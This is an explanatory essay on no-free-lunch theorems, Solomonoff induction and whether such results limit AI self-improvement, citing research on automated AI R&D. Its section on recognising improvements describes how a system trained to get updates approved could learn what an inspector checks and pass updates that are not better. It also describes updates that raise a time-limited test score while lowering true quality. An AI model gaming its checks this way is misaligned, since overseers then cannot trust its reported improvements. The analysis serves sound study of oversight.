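Solomonoff induction avoids choosing a limited model by including every program. It gives a program that is *ℓ* bits long a weight of 2<sup>−*ℓ*</sup>, which is the chance of typing that program by tossing a coin for each bit. No program in the list is the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight at or below 1. If *ν*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*) is the probability that program *i* gives to a sequence *x*, and *w*<sub>*i*</sub> is the program's weight, then the mixture gives *x* the probability

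*M*(*x*) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *w*<sub>*i*</sub> *ν*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*)

None of the terms in this sum is negative, so *M*(*x*) is at least as large as any one of them, *w*<sub>*i*</sub> *ν*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*). With loss measured in bits, as for the coin-toss predictors earlier, taking logarithms gives

loss of *M* − loss of program *i* ≤ log<sub>2</sub>(1/*w*<sub>*i*</sub>) = *ℓ*<sub>*i*</sub>

The left-hand side is the mixture's regret, or how much worse it does than the program. It never exceeds the program's length, for any sequence of any length. If a 300-bit program predicts a million coin tosses perfectly, the mixture loses at most 300 bits on them, compared with a million bits for a predictor that always gives even odds. The half-and-half mixture described earlier, which had a regret of 1 bit, is a small case of the same argument.

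*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) treats Solomonoff induction as a gold standard that assumes the data have some structure without specifying what kind. Wolpert replies that work of this type just assumes a prior that favours short programs, then finds that some algorithms do better under it. Both descriptions are accurate. The prior is far broader than a family of straight lines, but it is still an assumption. If no short program predicts the data well, the predictions can be poor even though the bound holds.

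Computers can only approximate the full mixture. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that this is a problem because two computable approximations do not always come to agree as data accumulate. Long-run agreement was supposed to make the choice of starting point harmless.

### The choice of programming language

The weights in the mixture depend on the programming language, but this matters less for prediction as data accumulate. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, explains that if some program generates a binary sequence exactly, the number of wrong predictions is at most the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, so changing the language shifts that limit by at most a fixed amount.

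But a learner with only three observations may never get past that amount. If the language has a short command for the cubic and no short way to write *f*(*x*) = *x*, the cubic is the simpler rule. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any prior amounts to a preference for simplicity in some code, one that gives short names to whatever is likely under the prior. For sequences up to any fixed length, one can choose a language that gives Solomonoff induction almost any starting probabilities.

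The problem is worse for a system that acts. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) study AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses Solomonoff induction to predict the results of its actions and then chooses the best plan. They construct priors that make AIXI misbehave drastically and never recover. Similarly, a person who is nearly certain that a restaurant's food is poisonous will never learn otherwise if the only way to find out is to eat there, although they would eventually learn whether the restaurant is good if they could read about it.

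Leike and Hutter also show that a common measure of an agent's intelligence depends on the language. With a suitable choice of language, AIXI scores close to the minimum, and any computable policy can score close to the maximum. Allowing only "natural" languages, such as those with a short translation to and from some reference language, would still require someone to choose the reference language, as Leike notes.

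### Following whichever method has done best

In *Hume's Problem Solved* (2019), the philosopher Gerhard Schurz defends a strategy he calls meta-induction, which learns from the track records of all the methods available to it. He argues that, whatever the world is like, this strategy cannot do much worse in the long run than the best of those methods, though he does not try to prove that induction will succeed. Inductive methods have a better record so far than guessing, so meta-induction would currently rely on them.

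Wolpert explains the idea with a simplified strategy that always copies the current leader. Suppose one weather forecaster is right every day and another is wrong every day. The strategy copies the good forecaster from the second day on, so it is wrong on at most one day. But it can do badly if the lead keeps changing. Suppose Ann is right on odd days and Bill on even days, and the strategy copies Bill whenever they are tied. It copies Bill on the first day, when he is wrong, and Ann on the second, when she is wrong. This pattern repeats, so the strategy is wrong every day, while each forecaster is right half the time.

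Better strategies, including the ones Schurz defends, weight each forecaster according to its past success. If the forecasters state probabilities, then by the mixture argument an equal mixture of two always stays within 1 bit of the better one.

Wolpert accepts such guarantees but denies that they solve Hume's problem. Averaged over all possible sequences of weather, a strategy that guesses "rain" or "dry" is right half the time, however it uses the forecasters. A good strategy has an advantage only when we compare methods head to head. In a year without rain, it makes hundreds more correct guesses than a forecaster who predicts rain every day, but it does slightly worse than that forecaster in a great many other possible years. Wolpert argues that under standard Bayesian decision theory, this pattern gives no reason to prefer the strategy, because only its expected performance counts.

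That argument will convince someone who has a prior and wants the best average result under it. Someone who cannot settle on a prior may reasonably care more about never falling far behind any available alternative, and Schurz's guarantee gives them that. But the guarantee is only relative, so if every forecaster is hopeless, a strategy that depends on them will be too. Wolpert adds that scientists consider only a few theories at a time and seldom switch between them, so the guarantee has little bearing on how they work.

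Schurz also favours a prior that makes every overall frequency of ones equally likely, as Laplace's rule does, over a prior that makes every pattern equally likely. Wolpert objects that statistical physics relies on equally likely patterns, and that thousands of experiments support it. This is a weak defence of a uniform prior for learning in general, because if all patterns of experimental results were equally likely, we could learn nothing from those thousands of experiments about the next one.

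### Counting everything the learner already has

Ebtekar and colleagues combine Schurz's idea with Solomonoff induction. They ask which predictors are accessible to a particular learner, instead of looking for a language that is simple in an absolute sense. They measure how accessible something is by the length of the shortest instruction that leads to it. The text of *Hamlet* takes many pages to write out, but a computer with internet access can fetch it with one short command. No short command available this year will fetch next year's sports results.

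They therefore give the learner a store of background information, *q*, which contains everything it can already consult, including code, data and other programming languages. They write *M*<sup>*q*</sup> for Solomonoff induction with access to this store. Any better language available to the learner is already in *q*, so a short instruction is enough to switch to it.

Their main theorem compares *M*<sup>*q*</sup> with any rival predictor *μ*<sub>*p*</sub>, where *p* is the rival's code. For any data *x*,

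*L*(*M*<sup>*q*</sup>, *x*) − *L*(*μ*<sub>*p*</sub>, *x*) ≤ *MI*<sup>*q*</sup>(*p* : *x*) + *c*

*L* is the total loss in bits, and *c* is a constant that depends only on the reference computer. *MI*<sup>*q*</sup>(*p* : *x*) is the amount by which the learner's loss on *x* would fall if the learner were also given the rival's code. In words, a rival can beat the learner by a large margin only if the rival's code contains information that the learner lacks about the data.

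The proof is that a learner able to read the rival's code could run it by adding a short fixed instruction, and would then do about as well as the rival. So the rival's lead over the actual learner cannot be much larger than the benefit of reading the rival's code. For example, a program that contains next year's results would easily outperform the learner at predicting them, but nobody can write that program yet. A second theorem shows that no short program can be expected to create the missing information, even with random numbers. If all physical processes are computable, including those in an engineer's brain, then engineers who start from *q* cannot expect to design a much better predictor.

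The theorem does not guarantee accurate predictions. Ebtekar and colleagues state that the world may have no structure that *M*<sup>*q*</sup> can find, in which case the accessible rivals will predict badly too. They also give a guarantee against all rivals, accessible or not, for data from a process with a short description. They consider this guarantee weaker support, because the learner cannot know beforehand that the process has a short description.

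The theorem also holds only for predictors that state probabilities and for this measure of loss. If *M*<sup>*q*</sup> has to guess 0 or 1 each time, there is a sequence on which every guess is wrong. At least one of the rules "always 0" and "always 1" would be right at least half the time on that sequence, although the code for these rules contains almost no information about it. Ebtekar and colleagues doubt that such a sequence would arise naturally, since building it requires knowing what an uncomputable predictor will guess. The theorem also allows *M*<sup>*q*</sup> unlimited computing time. They think current AI systems may roughly approximate *M*<sup>*q*</sup>, but call the evidence preliminary.

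This answers the language problem better than picking a favourite language does, because it explains why a learner should start from what it has. It does not show that this starting point is a good guide to the world. Earlier experience cannot show this either, because the same counting argument applies to learning from past problems.

### Impossibility without averages

Some no free lunch results need neither a uniform average nor any prior. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, considers a learner that sees an endless sequence of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and guesses each digit before seeing it. The learner succeeds if all its guesses are right from some point on.

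Every method fails on far more sequences than it succeeds on. When a method succeeds on a sequence, the digits after its last mistake match its guesses, so the digits up to that point determine the rest. These finite beginnings can be arranged in a numbered list, so the method's successes can be too, but no numbered list can contain all infinite sequences. Belot also considers a more lenient standard, which allows infinitely many mistakes as long as their share shrinks towards zero. The successes then no longer fit in a list, but they are still negligible by a standard topological measure of size.

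Every method also has an "evil twin" that always guesses the opposite, and the two never succeed on the same sequence. Any method can also be improved. Given a list of sequences it fails on, a new method can succeed on all of them and on everything the old method could learn. The new method switches between the old method and the list each time it makes a mistake. When it uses the list, it follows the first sequence that fits the digits so far. So some methods are strictly better than others, though none is best. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this conflicts with the slogan that all learning algorithms are equivalent.

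Belot's results avoid the usual complaint about uniform distributions, but they still cover every sequence, and most sequences have no pattern that anyone would hope to predict. The sequences that programs can generate fit in a numbered list, so a method that no computer could run can succeed on all of them. No computable method can do this, because the sequence described earlier, which contradicts the method's every guess, is also computable.

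### Justification and performance

Hume's question remains unanswered. Sterkenburg and Grünwald's guarantee is relative to a model, Schurz's to the available methods, and Ebtekar and colleagues' to the learner's information. None of these guarantees provides an assumption-free reason to expect the next prediction to be right.

A learner's performance depends on how well its bias matches the problems it meets, not on whether anyone can justify that bias. People predicted eclipses long before Hume argued that induction cannot be justified, and his argument did not make such predictions less accurate. Human science lacks the same justification as machine learning, so this lack cannot by itself keep machines below the human level or stop them from going beyond it.

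The gap matters more to people who want assurance in advance. Developers cannot rule out "saferous" behaviour merely because they have seen only safe responses in training. They also need a reason to think that the conditions of use will resemble those of training in the relevant ways.

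## Whether the theorems limit self-improvement

The argument against self-improvement is that a system improving itself is either searching through possible designs or learning from past problems how to handle new ones, and the averaging theorems cover both. So across all possible problems, no redesign is better on average than the design it replaces, and no way of choosing redesigns beats picking them at random. A system therefore cannot expect to keep improving itself.

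A self-improving system cannot avoid the theorems just by learning from experience which redesigns work, because the theorems also apply to learning how to learn.

### Learning from past problems

Suppose the traveller who has eaten oatmeal in forty hotels had three breakfasts at each. Every hotel has one of eight possible records, from TTT (all tasty) to NNN (none tasty). The first forty hotels never changed their recipe, so each record was TTT or NNN. At the forty-first, the first two bowls are tasty.

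There are 8<sup>41</sup> possible histories of forty-one hotels. Eight of them match the records of the forty hotels the traveller has visited, one for each possible record at the new hotel. Two of those eight also match the two tasty bowls at the new hotel. The third bowl is tasty in one and not in the other. If every history counts equally, the forty earlier hotels give the traveller no information about the third bowl.

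Ebtekar and colleagues prove this for any series of *N* problems, each with *n* inputs and *k* possible outputs. Suppose a learner has seen the complete answers to *m* of the problems. Then *k*<sup>(*N*−*m*)*n*</sup> histories remain possible, and each of the *k*<sup>*n*</sup> possible target functions for the next problem occurs in *k*<sup>(*N*−*m*−1)*n*</sup> of them. They prove it by numbering the target functions and treating the problems as inputs and the numbers as outputs, so the counting result for unseen inputs applies unchanged. Repeating this step would extend the result to learning how to learn how to learn, and to every higher level.

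Wolpert describes a version of the theorems that is closer to self-improvement. Two professors, Smith and Jones, each design a search algorithm for every problem they receive, and someone records whose algorithm did better. One rule predicts that whoever has won most often will keep winning, and the opposite rule predicts that the winner will start to lose. Across all possible records, the two rules do equally well, even if Jones always submits random search. A self-improving system applies the first rule to the old and new versions of its program when it tests both on past tasks and keeps the one that scored better.

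### A population that never adapts

Our microbial ancestors presumably knew very little, so evolution looks like learning that started from nothing. Ebtekar and colleagues test this idea with a toy model.

Each creature in the model has a fixed rule that gives an output from 0 to 18 for every input from 0 to 18. The population is infinite, so it has variety without mutations. Each day has one input, and a creature survives only if its rule returns that number. The inputs on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11.

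Suppose the initial population contains every possible rule in equal numbers. One creature in 19 survives each day, which leaves one in 6,859 after three days. The survivors all handle 4, 8 and 11 correctly, but when a new input arrives on the fourth day, again only one in 19 survives. This is because selection has removed only the creatures that were wrong about the old inputs, so the survivors' answers to new inputs are as varied as before.

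A small bias in the initial population changes the outcome. Suppose 1% of the creatures follow the rule "output equals input" and the other 99% are spread evenly over all rules. About 6% of the population survives the first day. After three days, the creatures with the simple rule make up almost 99% of those left, so about 99% of the remaining population survives the fourth day. If only one creature in a million starts with the simple rule, selection takes a little longer, but about 73% of those left after five days survive the sixth.

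Mathematically, the initial population is a prior, and selection updates it as a statistician updates probabilities. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that evolution can never learn a bias without an uneven start. They think real evolution had one. Molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing machines, perhaps even before life began, so rules that a simple circuit can compute turn up more often than others.

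### The search for a search

William Dembski and Robert Marks, who support intelligent design (the view that living things show evidence of a designer), made a related argument in their 2010 paper *The Search for a Search*. A good search method finds things that blind guessing would almost never find. But someone has to find the method first, and Dembski and Marks argue that this is at least as hard as finding those things by blind guessing.

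Suppose that one design in a million works, so a blind guess succeeds one time in a million. Some search methods do much better and others do worse, but if we weight them so that together they favour no design over any other, their average chance of success is also one in a million. At most two methods in a million can then succeed half the time or more, since otherwise the average would be higher. Picking a method blindly and then using it is therefore no better overall than guessing the design directly. Dembski and Marks measure a method's advantage over guessing in bits. Raising the chance of success from one in a million to one half is worth about 19 bits, and they hold that those bits must have a source.

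Critics have mostly disputed the claim that this average describes nature. In 2007, the mathematician Olle Häggström replied to an earlier version of Dembski's argument that if every assignment of fitness to DNA sequences were equally likely, changing a single letter of an organism's DNA would be as harmful as replacing all of it with a random string. Real organisms usually survive small mutations. In 2015, the biologist Joe Felsenstein and the computer scientist Tom English replied to the later argument that most of the methods in the average don't resemble a reproducing population. A population whose fitter members leave more offspring already does much better than blind search, and ordinary physics tends to give similar organisms similar fitness.

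Dembski and Marks are right that a successful search method needs an advantage that blind choice is very unlikely to supply. But this does not show that the advantage must come from an intelligent designer or that a system cannot acquire it from its surroundings.

### The premise that fails

A redesign can be better on the problems a system will meet even if no redesign is better across all possible problems. The last step of the argument against self-improvement is therefore invalid. In practice, people judge a redesign by the tasks they want done.

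Once we fix the probability of each target function, the inner product formula gives every method's expected performance. A finite problem has finitely many methods that make no random choices, so at least one of them has the highest expected performance. Wolpert notes that designers should, strictly speaking, calculate which method is best for their problems, although in practice they rely on informal arguments. Unless the probabilities meet the conditions under which all methods tie, a system may be able to improve by switching to a better method.

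Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, accepts that any procedure for choosing how to set up a problem rests on choices of its own, so adding another level of procedure never removes the need for an assumption. But Fauriat also accepts that some ways of setting up a given problem are demonstrably better than others.

Suppose a kitchen robot gets a new brand of oats every week and must find a good cooking time. It starts with Ada's method, which tries short, then medium, then long. Slow brands need more cooking, so their target function is 001 or 011. Quick brands burn easily, so theirs is 100 or 110. Within each type, the two functions are equally common. In this town 80% of brands are slow, but the robot doesn't know this.

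As in the two kitchens, Ada's method suits quick brands, and Ben's, which tries long first, suits slow ones. For this mixture, Ada's method averages 2.2 tries and Ben's averages 1.2. Each week the robot records whether the brand was quick or slow. It uses Ben's method if most brands so far were slow, and Ada's otherwise.

| Brands seen so far | Chance that the robot uses Ben's method | Average tries for the next brand |
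|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.20 |
| 1 | 80% | 1.40 |
| 3 | 90% | 1.30 |
| 9 | 98% | 1.22 |

No method can average fewer than 1.2 tries on this mixture of brands, so after nine weeks the robot is close to the best possible performance.

To make this improvement, the robot needed the weekly results and the assumption that future brands will resemble past ones. It could not have made the improvement by studying its own program, because nothing in the program indicates which brands the town sells. A contrary robot that used Ada's method whenever most brands had been slow would still need about 2.2 tries after nine weeks. That robot would do better in a town where nearly every brand changed type in the tenth week. Towns like that cancel out the others in the uniform average, but this gives no reason to think the robot is in one.

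So self-improvement requires a starting bias and information from outside, but a system that has both can improve a great deal. Suppose a million designs are arranged in a row so that quality rises steadily to a single peak and then falls. A system that tests designs in random order needs about 500,000 tests on average to reach the peak. A system can instead compare two neighbouring designs near the middle, keep the half on the better side, and repeat, which takes about 40 tests. The two methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible ways of assigning quality to the designs, but in this case the second is more than 10,000 times faster.

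The theorems set no upper limit on gains of this kind, or on how many successive redesigns can produce them. The robot's progress stopped at 1.2 tries because of the mixture of brands it faced, and a system with harder and more varied problems would have more room to improve. The averaging theorems don't address whether it would find those improvements with reasonable effort.

### How good the starting bias has to be

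A starting bias can be wrong in detail and still be useful, provided the system can revise it. In the reply published by MIRI, Yudkowsky compares two predictors that both begin by giving heads a probability of 73%. The first always gives that answer, while the second follows Laplace's rule as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails. If the coin lands heads 7% of the time, the second predictor's estimate falls to about 13% after a thousand tosses and below 8% after ten thousand, while the first predictor's estimate stays at 73%.

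Yudkowsky suggests that human motor skills might resemble either predictor. The part of the brain that controls movement could be permanently specialised for a human body, or it could merely begin with a strong expectation of having one. In either case, people have learned to drive cars and fly aeroplanes using the rest of their intelligence. A self-improving system might likewise work around any parts it cannot retrain.

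He also points out that human civilisation learned without an outside teacher. People invented writing, statistics and controlled experiments, which made them better at learning. If the averaging theorems ruled out sustained self-improvement, they would also rule out this history.

### Choosing among methods

The kitchen robot chooses between existing methods instead of inventing one. A program that searches among search methods is a hyper-heuristic. In 2009 Riccardo Poli and Mario Graff proved that hyper-heuristics can have a free lunch in some practical situations, meaning that some do better than others.

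A hyper-heuristic's inputs are methods, and a method's score is its performance on some problem. All hyper-heuristics are certain to tie only if the set of possible score patterns is closed under permutation. On the function 001, Ada needs three tries and Ben needs one, but there is no function among the eight on which Ada needs one and Ben needs three. The set of score patterns is therefore not closed, so hyper-heuristics are not certain to tie, even though the set of all eight functions is closed.

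This gives a hyper-heuristic some information that the ordinary theorem would not. If Ada's method takes three tries, Ben's method certainly takes one on the same function. But the hyper-heuristic gets this information only once it has already found the good cooking time. Over all the functions, Ada and Ben still tie. To benefit from choosing the better method, a hyper-heuristic has to be run on the same function again or on similar ones, and relying on similar ones again requires an assumption about which functions are likely.

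### The exception for self-play

The averaging theorem for search does not cover systems that improve by playing against themselves, as Wolpert and Macready show in *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* (2005). In ordinary search, a method's performance depends only on the scores it has collected, but in self-play the training games are used to choose a champion, whose quality depends on how it does against opponents it may never have met.

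Suppose a program has two strategies, A and B, and an opponent has two possible replies. Each of the four pairings is a win or a loss for the program, so there are 16 possible games. The program can play two training matches before it chooses one strategy, its champion, to face an opponent who will find the best reply. The champion wins only if it beats both replies.

| Procedure | Games in which the champion is safe |
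|---|---|
| Enter A without any training | 4 of 16 |
| Test A and B against the same reply, then enter one that won | 6 of 16 |
| Test A against both replies, then enter A if it won twice and B otherwise | 7 of 16 |

Testing A against both replies produces a safe champion in the 4 games where A wins twice. In the other 12 games, the program enters B untested, and B is safe in 3 of them. The broader test, in which A and B each play once, produces no safe champion in the 4 games where both lose. In the other 12, the champion has beaten one reply, and it also beats the other in 6 of them.

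Both training procedures produce each possible pair of results in exactly four of the 16 games, as the search theorem requires. They differ only in how much those results reveal about the champion. If A loses its first game, no further test can make it safe, so the program can enter B at once. It still gets a safe champion in 7 of the 16 games, but needs an average of 1.5 training games instead of 2.

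Wolpert and Macready work out the general case for a program with *l* strategies, an opponent with *l* replies, and *l* training games. Payoffs range evenly from 0 to 1, and a champion's quality is its payoff against the worst possible reply. Averaged over all games, a champion that the program picks without training has a quality of

1/(1 + *l*)

If the program tests one strategy against every reply, the average rises to

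[1 + (*l*/(1 + *l*))<sup>1+*l*</sup>] / (1 + *l*)

With ten strategies, these come to about 0.091 and 0.123, and testing each strategy once gives 0.100. As the number of strategies grows, the advantage of testing one strategy thoroughly approaches 37%, while the advantage of testing each one once approaches zero.

The way a program chooses its champion also matters. If two programs play identical training games, but one then enters the strategy that looks best and the other enters the one that looks worst, the first program does better on average, even when all games are weighted equally.

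Wolpert and Macready's simulation of the two training procedures supports only a claim about average performance, not their claim that some self-play procedures are superior on all problems. Depending on the number of strategies, the thorough test does at least as well as the broad one in roughly 62% to 74% of games, and worse in the rest. The exception also requires a champion. In most biological evolution, no winner goes on to face a final opponent, and Wolpert and Macready conclude that the ordinary theorem applies there.

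For a self-improving system, the result means that some ways of testing new versions against each other are better than others, even without any assumption about the game. But the gain is modest because the uniform average removes all structure, so how a strategy does against one reply can't be used to predict how it does against another.

AlphaGo Zero, the best-known success of self-play, had far more structure to work with. It appeared in 2017, less than two years after the original AlphaGo, and had a simpler design. The original had started from records of human games. Self-play worked so well because Go is a single game with fixed rules, where lessons from one position often carry over to others. The rules also gave reliable feedback by determining who won each game. Yudkowsky does not count AlphaGo Zero as a system redesigning itself.

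### The record of AI improving AI

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which edits its own code, comes closer to that idea. Jenny Zhang and colleagues reported in 2025 that it raised its score from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software projects. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, its score rose from about 14% to 31%. The program changed the code around its language model but not the model itself, for example by adding better tools for viewing and editing files.

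These gains fit the conditions described above. The language model had learned from a huge amount of human writing and code, which gave the program a strong starting bias, and the test results gave it outside information about which changes helped. The results show that some redesigns are better than others on real programming tasks, but not how far the process could go, especially since the same kinds of test both guided the changes and measured the gains.

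AI companies now use their models throughout the work of building new ones. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports daily bills of up to $23,000 for the heaviest users.

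People still direct this work. In a September report, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Staff set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. The company warned that overall progress would probably speed up less than its measures of coding and experiments suggested.

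METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tracks a model's ability by the length of task it can complete half the time, where length means the time a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, most of which involve software. It was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who attempted them.

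The rate of growth is more certain than the lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would change the estimated lengths by a factor of 2.3.

Longer tasks show that models are becoming more capable, but not how much they speed up research. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned them to work with either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The experiment compared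 a newer model with an older one on a single task, so it does not show how much either model helps over working alone.

The broadest estimate covers all of Anthropic. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that METR concluded capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses this removal and adds that much of the evidence was open to several interpretations.

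Gains are weaker on tasks where nobody can check success automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and that its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to the article, reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, has driven progress in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply when success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. We would expect this if improvement depends on outside information, though such tasks may also be harder for other reasons.

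Faster progress so far does not settle whether progress will keep accelerating. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the process into stages: more capable models do more research work, that work adds to total research effort, and total effort produces more capable models. Davidson thinks the evidence from Anthropic shows the first stage is much stronger than he had believed. He is less sure that extra research work will keep producing progress if computing power does not grow with it.

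## Limits on self-improvement that rest on other grounds

The averaging theorems do not rule out self-improvement, because real problems have structure. Some other arguments against unlimited self-improvement do not average over problems, so that structure does not refute them. Several are theorems about computer programs and hold however orderly the world is.

### Recognising an improvement

Suppose an inspector program decides which updates the kitchen robot installs, and it always gives a verdict. The owner wants it to approve every update that is an improvement and reject every update that isn't. Moser and colleagues prove that no program can do both for every possible update.

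The proof uses an update that contains a copy of the inspector. When the robot runs the update, it first computes the inspector's verdict on the update's own code. It burns the oatmeal if the verdict is "approve" and cooks it perfectly if the verdict is "reject". If the robot's present program burns the oatmeal, approving the update is a mistake because the update would then burn it too, and rejecting the update is a mistake because it would then have cooked the oatmeal perfectly. The inspector must either approve or reject, so it is wrong about this update either way.

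In the paper's version, a program scores 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and 0 otherwise. The present program outputs 0, and the candidate outputs 0 if accepted and 1 if rejected. The candidate has to refer to its own complete code, and Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in logic, guarantees that such programs exist. The argument works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour, as long as some behaviour scores higher than another.

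Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. That 1953 theorem shows that no program can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Yampolskiy had already cited the theorem in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, arguing that a system searching through arbitrary programs could not test whether they were intelligent.

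Moser and colleagues add the explicit candidate and a similar proof about search. A searcher has an easier task than an inspector, because it only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals if the list contains any. It may even read the code of the program that writes the list. But the first proposal can be a program that works well unless the searcher picks it, and all the others can be copies of the present program. The searcher then fails whatever it picks, because choosing the first proposal makes it bad and the others improve nothing. The paper comes with a version of its three numbered theorems in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check.

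Adding randomness doesn't help. If an inspector tossed coins and was wrong at most one time in three, another program could work through every possible sequence of tosses and calculate the chance that the inspector approves a given update. By approving only updates with a chance above one half, that program would always be right, which the theorem rules out. Keeping the inspector's code secret makes the troublesome update harder to write, but the update still exists.

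The theorem applies to an inspector that must be right about every possible program, however long it runs. It therefore rules out a universal guarantee but leaves improvement possible. An inspector can easily avoid approving bad programs by rejecting everything, or avoid rejecting good ones by approving everything. Schmidhuber's Gödel Machine accepts only changes that come with a proof, so it never approves a bad one if its proof system is sound. Moser and colleagues show that any such design misses infinitely many real improvements, though it may still find many others.

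If whatever writes the updates has no information about the inspector, it is reasonable to hope that such perverse updates never turn up in an orderly world. But a system trained to get its updates approved can learn what the inspector looks for, and may then find updates that pass without being better, however orderly the world is.

Moser and colleagues note that their theorems do not cover an inspector that consults a person, because a person is not a program. But if everything a brain does is computable, a person who always gave a verdict would also be wrong about some update. The limit would then apply to human engineers too, yet they have been improving software for decades.

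### Tests with a time limit

The guarantee holds again if the owner limits both the number of proposals and the time allowed for generating and testing each one. The inspector can then run every proposal up to the limit and pick one that beats the present program, if any does. The troublesome update now runs out of time and scores 0, because it has to run the inspector, which itself runs updates for up to the full time limit. The limits can vary from case to case if the inspector can calculate them in advance.

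But this guarantee covers only the score within the time limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which every step raises the measured score and lowers the true one. Suppose the robot cooks six dishes and the inspector waits ten minutes for each. At first the robot cooks all six well but takes an hour on each, so the inspector counts none of them. Each update then makes one dish fast and spoils another.

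| Updates accepted | Good and fast | Good but slow | Spoiled | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

With 2*k* dishes, *k* updates raise the measured score from 0 to *k* while the true score falls from 2*k* to *k*. None of these updates contains a copy of the inspector or depends on its verdict. The inspector misses the loss because it never sees a slow dish finished.

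The construction shows that such a series is possible, not that it is common. The series also cannot continue indefinitely. A dish that is good after ten minutes also counts as good in the true score, so the true score can never fall below the measured one, and after the third update any further rise in the measured score must raise the true score as well. The measured score sets no such floor if an update can pass the test without doing the task. Moser and colleagues suggest repeating the tests from time to time with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss here. It is an open question how fast the scores could diverge if the proposals adapted to that schedule.

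### Training on a model's own output

Language models can now write training data for their own successors. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) examines whether a model can improve by training on its own output.

A model of hotel breakfasts might give each bowl a 70% chance of being tasty when the true figure is 50%. It generates millions of imaginary bowls, and its successor learns to predict them. On these bowls, a successor that copies the 70% figure has an average log loss of about 0.88 bits per bowl. A successor that used the correct 50% would have a loss of 1 bit, so training would push it back towards the error.

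In general, if *Q* is the old model's distribution of outputs and *R* is the successor's, the successor's average loss is

*H*(*Q*) + *D*(*Q* ‖ *R*)

*H*(*Q*) is the old model's loss on its own output, and the successor cannot change this loss. *D*(*Q* ‖ *R*) is the extra loss from any difference between the two models. It is zero only when they are the same, so the successor with the lowest loss is an exact copy of the old model.

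A copy made from a limited number of samples is inexact, but the differences are random and not improvements. In a simple model where each generation copies the frequencies in *N* samples from the previous one, the chance that two outputs differ falls on average by a fraction 1/*N* each generation. With 100 samples, that chance falls on average to about 37% of its original value after 100 generations, and eventually every output is the same.

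Outside data can prevent this, even if their share of the training data shrinks towards zero. Suppose there is no sampling error and outside data make up 1/2 of the first round, 1/3 of the second, 1/4 of the third and so on. After 99 rounds, only 1% of the original error is left. If the shares are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, about half the error remains forever. In this model, the remaining error depends on the total amount of correction over all rounds, not on whether the share stays above a fixed level.

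The current version of the paper rejects as too strong the claim that the share must stay above such a level. It argues only that training a model to match its own output gives it no direction in which to improve, not that all self-training makes models worse or that neural networks cannot improve themselves. This holds however orderly the world is, because nothing in the training loop depends on the world.

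A training loop is not closed in this sense if something outside the model checks its output, even if a machine generates all the training data. A Go program can play every game against itself because the rules determine who wins. A proof checker can reject a model's proof however confident the model is. Running a program shows how fast it is, and an experiment can contradict the theory that suggested it. The systems described in the previous section were not closed loops either, because their changes had to pass programming tests.

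In a small experiment, Zenil and colleagues compared three systems that tried to find the short program behind a sequence of bits. The first, a closed loop, ended with 53.8% accuracy on outside data and found the right program in about 2% of cases. When an independent check supplied correct answers to randomly chosen queries, accuracy reached 99.0% and the system found the program in 87.5% of cases. Letting the system choose its queries brought both figures to 100%. The closed loop's poor result is hardly surprising, since it received no new facts. But all three systems agreed perfectly with the evidence they had accepted, so that agreement didn't show which of them were improving.

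A check can be more or less independent. In a separate test of 26 language models, one measure of the models' errors correlated more strongly between models of the same family (0.47) than between models of different families (0.29). Zenil and colleagues call this finding exploratory. If it holds up, a model is a weaker check on a model from its own family than on one from another family.

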